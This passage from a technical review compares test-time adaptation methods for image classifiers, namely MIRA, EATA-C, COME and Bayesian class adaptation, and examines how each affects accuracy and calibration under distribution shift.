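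Even with labels, a filter's own statistics don't reliably show whether it is working well. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used a Kalman filter to correct the forecasts of three frozen models on streams such as electricity use and road traffic. The filter's drift model combined discounting with a random walk. A monitor tracked the filter's errors, scaled by the filter's own covariance, and raised an alarm if they looked unusual.

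The filter adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. In the first 960 steps after the change, a detector running on the filter's errors raised no alarm in any of 45 runs, while the same detector running on the frozen models' errors raised one in 28 of them. The filter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 cases when true values were available immediately, but lost in 29 of 30 under two more realistic schemes for revealing them. A different correction method did better on most of the streams with its own settings, so these results don't show that online correction fails in general.

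A roadside camera doesn't get even delayed labels, so it can't monitor its errors. With little extra compute, it can keep the original network running alongside the filter and compare their predictions. Disagreement wouldn't show which one is right, but it would at least expose a filter that had started classifying every foggy shape as a truck.

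## Methods that gauge uncertainty without fitting a posterior

Fitting a posterior can show which predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. A simpler method is to perturb the classifier by a chosen amount and see which predictions change. SICL, from Nam and colleagues, perturbs the image's style instead. If simple perturbations improve confidence estimates as much as a posterior does, it's hard to justify fitting one and maintaining it over a data stream.

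### Gaussian noise on the last layer

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, come closest to Bayesian averaging. They average predictions over random versions of the last layer, but state that they don't fit a posterior. For each batch, MIRA does the following:

1. Run the pictures through the network once and store the features that enter the last layer.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the last layer at 16 scales $\sigma$, from 0.00001 to 5, with 300 draws at each scale.
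3. At each scale, compute the mutual information, which measures how much the draws disagree, and the agreement, which is the share of draws with the same top class as their average.
4. Choose the smallest $\sigma$ at which agreement is at least 90% and mutual information has risen by at least 3% of its range over the 16 scales. If no scale meets both conditions, ignore the agreement.
5. Make fresh draws at this scale, classify the batch with their average, and take a gradient step.

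The step changes the same normalisation parameters as TENT and leaves the last layer alone. For $B$ pictures and $S$ draws, the loss is

$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B w_i\Bigl[H(\bar p_i)+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S H(p_i^{(s)})\Bigr],\qquad w_i\;\propto\;e^{-\mathrm{MI}_i/0.25}\,\max_c\bar p_i(c),$$

where $p_i^{(s)}$ is the prediction from draw $s$, $\bar p_i$ is the average prediction, $\mathrm{MI}_i$ is the picture's mutual information, and the weights average 1 over the batch.

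Suppose two foggy pictures both have a logit of 2 for "truck" over "car", so a plug-in prediction gives each a 0.88 probability of "truck". The noise gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first picture and 1.5 for the second. Almost no noise draws change the predicted class for the first picture, but about 9% do for the second. Averaging over the draws lowers the probability of "truck" to 0.87 for the first picture and 0.81 for the second, and the second picture gets 62% as much weight in the update.

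MIRA adds more noise to the weights of features that are large in the current batch. Unlike the width of a Laplace approximation, the amount of noise doesn't depend on how well the training labels determined each weight, so Kim and colleagues call $\sigma$ a probing radius, not a posterior variance.

### How much the noise contributes

Kim and colleagues found that networks adapted with TENT can be either overconfident or underconfident. On ImageNet-C fog, the confidence of a ResNet-34 stayed above its accuracy throughout the stream, while the confidence of an EfficientNet-B0, a smaller convolutional network, stayed below its accuracy. MIRA narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in both. Averaging can't raise confidence above the mean confidence of the draws, so the improvement on EfficientNet-B0 probably comes from MIRA's loss, which has two entropy terms where TENT's has one.

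Another test used fixed noise scales on CIFAR-100-C snow. Very small noise left overconfident predictions unchanged. Moderate noise improved ECE and NLL while preserving most predicted classes, and large noise made confidence drop sharply.

With the automatic scale, MIRA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from TENT's 36.6% to 39.5%, lowered ECE from 4.8% to 3.6% and lowered NLL from 3.25 to 3.02. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.7%, ECE fell from 6.9% to 4.5%, and NLL fell from 1.25 to 1.19. The ablation on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-34 shows which parts of the method matter:

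| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 34.2 | 40.5 | 6.4 | 3.460 |
| TENT, loss doubled | 36.6 | 43.9 | 7.3 | 3.289 |
| Entropy of the average | 34.1 | 36.6 | 4.1 | 3.450 |
| Both entropy terms, equal weights | 36.4 | 39.6 | 4.4 | 3.281 |
| Full MIRA | 37.0 | 39.9 | 4.4 | 3.242 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from a stronger loss, since doubling TENT's loss gives nearly all of it. The noise mainly affects confidence. It lowers ECE by two to three points at almost the same accuracy, both between TENT and the entropy of the average and between doubled TENT and the two equally weighted terms. But it lowers NLL by only about 0.01, whereas averaging ten separate networks lowered NLL by about 0.25 in Zhou and Levine's online experiment on ImageNet-C.

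The noise helped more on CIFAR-10-C, where Kim and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length so that a stronger loss couldn't explain the result. The two noisy entropy terms lowered NLL from 0.446 to 0.391, while accuracy rose by only 0.35 points. TENT's mean confidence was 94% here, so its mistakes probably raised NLL more. Weighting the pictures lowered NLL by a further 0.01.

### Choosing the scale without labels

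Replacing the posterior with chosen noise still leaves the width of the distribution to be chosen. The 3% threshold largely determines how much averaging lowers confidence. Raising it to 10% improved ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 4.5% to 3.0%. On ImageNet-C, the same change worsened ECE from 3.6% to 7.9%, and mean confidence fell to 31% at an accuracy of 38%. Unlabelled images can't determine which threshold is better, just as they can't determine $\beta$ in a Gibbs posterior.

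The agreement condition matters less than the description suggests. At the default settings, no ImageNet-C batch and only 23% of CIFAR-100-C batches met both conditions, so mutual information alone usually set the scale. With 9 candidate scales instead of 16, ImageNet-C accuracy fell by a point and ECE more than doubled.

MIRA needs little extra time because it reuses the stored features. With a ResNet-34, it took 1.8 times as long as the unadapted network but used 3.7 times the memory. TENT took 1.2 times as long and used 2.2 times the memory. Adding noise to the last two layers instead lowered NLL from 3.27 to 3.24, but took 39 times as long and worsened ECE.

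Noise in the last layer also does not reveal when a network's features have collapsed. On a stream where conditions changed and related images appeared close together, TENT had an accuracy of 14.8% and a mean confidence of 97%. With MIRA, accuracy was 15.2% and confidence was still 97%. In another test, MIRA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by three points and slightly improved ECE, but NLL worsened from 2.71 to 2.93.

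Kim and colleagues compare MIRA directly with PETAL on CIFAR-100-C:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 67.1 | 7.8 | 1.287 | 125 |
| CoTTA | 64.2 | 5.3 | 1.417 | 1,142 |
| PETAL | 62.3 | 5.8 | 1.506 | 1,586 |
| MIRA | 67.8 | 5.6 | 1.240 | 157 |

MIRA is clearly faster, but the other differences are hard to interpret. Each result comes from a single run, and CoTTA's scores are identical to those in a separate experiment without resets. TENT usually collapses on such a stream, so its accuracy of 67% suggests that it was reset between corruptions. PETAL's accuracy was six points lower than in Brahma and Rai's own experiment, which used larger batches. In a fairer test on a continuous stream, adding MIRA to CoTTA raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.2% and lowered ECE from 5.3% to 3.4% and NLL from 1.42 to 1.35.

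### Disagreement as a training signal

EATA-C, the method in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, uses disagreement only to train the network. It builds on EATA, which minimises entropy on pictures that are neither too uncertain nor too similar to earlier ones. For each selected picture, EATA-C also runs a sub-network that skips random layers. The networks in the study were trained with random skipping, so they still work when layers are missing.

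EATA-C replaces the usual entropy loss with two terms. The first is a KL divergence that moves a sub-network's prediction towards a mixture of that prediction and the full network's. Like CoTTA's loss, it has no gradient when the two predictions agree, however uncertain they are. The second term makes the sub-network more confident if both networks predict the same top class, and less confident if they don't. The full network, which shares the sub-network's weights, then makes the prediction without averaging.

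The table gives accuracy and ECE (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network and stream | EATA | EATA-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, reset for each corruption | 48.4 / 8.1 | 49.0 / 4.6 |
| ResNet-50, no resets | 48.4 / 14.3 | 49.5 / 5.7 |
| Vision transformer, reset for each corruption | 61.8 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 3.3 |
| Vision transformer, no resets | 62.6 / 14.6 | 66.7 / 5.1 |

Without resets, EATA's ECE nearly doubles although its accuracy hardly changes, so measuring accuracy alone can miss a loss of calibration on a long stream. EATA-C prevents most of this loss with a single setting of the parameters. In the same study, a ResNet-50 that only recomputes its normalisation statistics had a lower ECE than EATA-C, at 2.7%, but an accuracy of just 33.7%.

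On the transformer with resets, the KL term alone gave an accuracy of 65.6% and an ECE of 3.3%. Adding the second term lowered ECE to 2.5%, though selecting pictures to save computation raised it again. The KL term also gave useful results on street scenes in changing weather without the second term or the selection. From the first to the last of ten cycles, the overlap score rose from 71.0% to 72.0% in fog and from 44.3% to 48.7% at night.

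EATA-C does contain something close to a posterior. To prevent forgetting, it adds the penalty

$$\beta\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the original value of a parameter and $\omega_i$ is an estimate of its Fisher information from ordinary, unlabelled pictures. This has the same form as the $\log q$ term in BACS and PETAL. Removing it from the full method cost 0.6 points of accuracy but raised ECE by only 0.1 points, so it doesn't explain the better calibration. The study has no comparison with BACS or PETAL and reports no NLL.

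### Limiting confidence with an evidential model

COME, from Zhang and colleagues, needs neither random draws nor sub-networks. It treats the logits as evidence for the classes, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_k$ (negative ones count as zero), let $S=\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Each class gets a belief $b_k$, and the remainder is a general uncertainty $u$:

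$$b_k=\frac{e^{z_k}-1}{S},\qquad u=\frac KS,\qquad u+\sum_k b_k=1 .$$

COME minimises the entropy of this whole list instead of the entropy of the class probabilities. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving weight to $u$, which makes the prediction more uncertain.

However, $u$ depends on more than the network's prediction. Softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.88 whether the logits for "truck" and "car" are 2 and 0 or 4 and 2, but $u$ is 0.24 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The ordinary training loss is the same in both cases, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it, so $u$ is partly a by-product of training.

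The second part of COME tries to keep $u$ near its value in the original network. This would limit confidence. Every $e^{z_k}$ is at least 1, so the classes other than the top one have at least $(K-1)/S$ of the total probability, and

$$\text{confidence}\;\le\;1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,u .$$

With a thousand classes and $u$ held at 0.3, confidence could not exceed 0.70. Zhang and colleagues' published bound is far weaker, allowing a confidence of practically 1 with a thousand classes, because their proof uses $\log S$ where the definition of $u$ has $S$. COME doesn't enforce either bound, because it never compares $u$ with the original network's value. It only blocks the part of the gradient that would lengthen an image's logit vector, and updates to shared parameters can still change $u$.

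COME nevertheless raised TENT's average accuracy on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer from 52.8% to 61.2%, with almost no extra running time. Much of the gain came from preventing collapse on two corruptions, snow (10.5% to 58.4%) and frost (26.4% to 61.3%). The average gain on the other 13 was 3.5 points. In a stream without resets, another entropy method, SAR, had fallen to 0.1% accuracy by the time it reached fog, but with COME it scored 72.2%.

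The evidential model contributes little of the average gain. Minimising the new entropy without restricting the logits gave an average accuracy of 52.7%, while minimising ordinary entropy with the restriction gave 60.9%. Combining the two helped in the worst case, raising accuracy from 25.5% with the restriction alone to 51.7%.

Zhang and colleagues use low confidence to flag likely mistakes and measure how often correct predictions are flagged. COME lowered this rate for TENT from 70.1% to 66.5%, a modest improvement in ranking predictions. This doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, and the paper reports no ECE or NLL. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the restriction may be less effective when the original network is overconfident.

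Zhang and colleagues seem to use the wrong figure for BACS in their ImageNet-C comparison. They give it an accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for TENT with COME and 58.1% for EATA with COME. But 56.1% is the online accuracy of Zhou and Levine's penalised single network, and their full ensemble reached 61.8%. The experimental conditions also differ, since ordinary TENT was five points less accurate in Zhang and colleagues' run than in Zhou and Levine's.

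### Bayes' theorem over classes

Bayesian Class Adaptation, like BayesTTA, applies Bayes' theorem to classes and not to network parameters. In 2025, Zhou, Ye and colleagues, in *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, used it to adapt CLIP with the formula

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(\mu_m\mid x)\,P(y\mid\mu_m).$$

The sum runs over the clusters an image might belong to, and each $\mu_m$ is a class prototype, initially the embedding of a text prompt. The method treats the network and prototypes as known, so although the sum resembles marginalisation, it does not average over parameters.

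When a prediction is confident enough, the method moves the nearest prototype slightly towards the picture and updates that prototype's class probabilities with the prediction. For example, if the "truck" prototype starts with a probability of 1 for "truck", a picture with a prediction of 0.6 for "truck" lowers this to 0.96 with the default settings. The prototype's predictions become less certain, but the change describes how clusters relate to labels. The method also counts the pictures assigned to each prototype. These counts could indicate how uncertain the prototype's position is, but the method uses them only to set the size of the updates.

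Across ten image datasets, average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.6%. Updating only the prototypes gave 66.9%, and updating only their class probabilities gave 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues report no calibration measure, so these gains are evidence for adapting the classes but have no direct bearing on averaging over parameters.

### Is a posterior unnecessary, or is a crude one enough?

EATA-C is the best evidence that calibration can improve without a posterior. It predicts with one parameter setting, and most of its improvement comes from a loss that doesn't reward confidence for its own sake. Temperature scaling was also competitive with posteriors in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, though it needed labels.

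Another possible explanation for MIRA's results is that its Gaussian noise acts as a rough posterior, even though it wasn't fitted to data. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of the last-layer Laplace approximation on networks that didn't adapt, one with fitted curvature and one that replaces the curvature with an identity matrix. On ImageNet-C, NLL was 4.65 for a single network, 4.50 for both versions and 4.17 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 2.06 for a single network, 1.93 with fitted curvature, 1.88 with the identity and 1.70 for an ensemble. Averaging around one network lowered NLL, with no advantage from fitting the curvature, and averaging separate networks lowered it two to three times as much.

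MIRA had much lower NLLs in the same comparison (3.21 and 1.35), but it was the only method that adapted to the images. In another experiment with the same kind of network, TENT by itself reached 1.41 on CIFAR-100-C. MIRA's lead over the ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a posterior is useful.

Disagreement between MIRA's draws seems to contain information that confidence lacks. Among batches whose average predictions had similar entropy, those with higher mutual information tended to be less accurate. However, this comparison pools different corruptions, so the type of corruption may explain part of the difference.

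To separate the two explanations, one could adapt a network once, store its features for every batch, and classify those features in four ways: with the unchanged last layer, with its logits divided by a temperature, with MIRA's noise, and with draws from a fitted posterior over the last layer. The temperature and the posterior's width should be set, without using labels, to give the same mean confidence as MIRA's noise. The last three methods would then differ only in which pictures they treat as uncertain.

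If the temperature matched the noise on NLL and Brier score, lower confidence would explain the benefit and averaging would be unnecessary. If the noise beat the temperature and matched the fitted posterior, crude averaging would be enough. Fitting a posterior would be worthwhile only if it improved the scores further. Adding an ensemble whose members are each adapted with the same loss would show how much is lost by averaging only near one solution.
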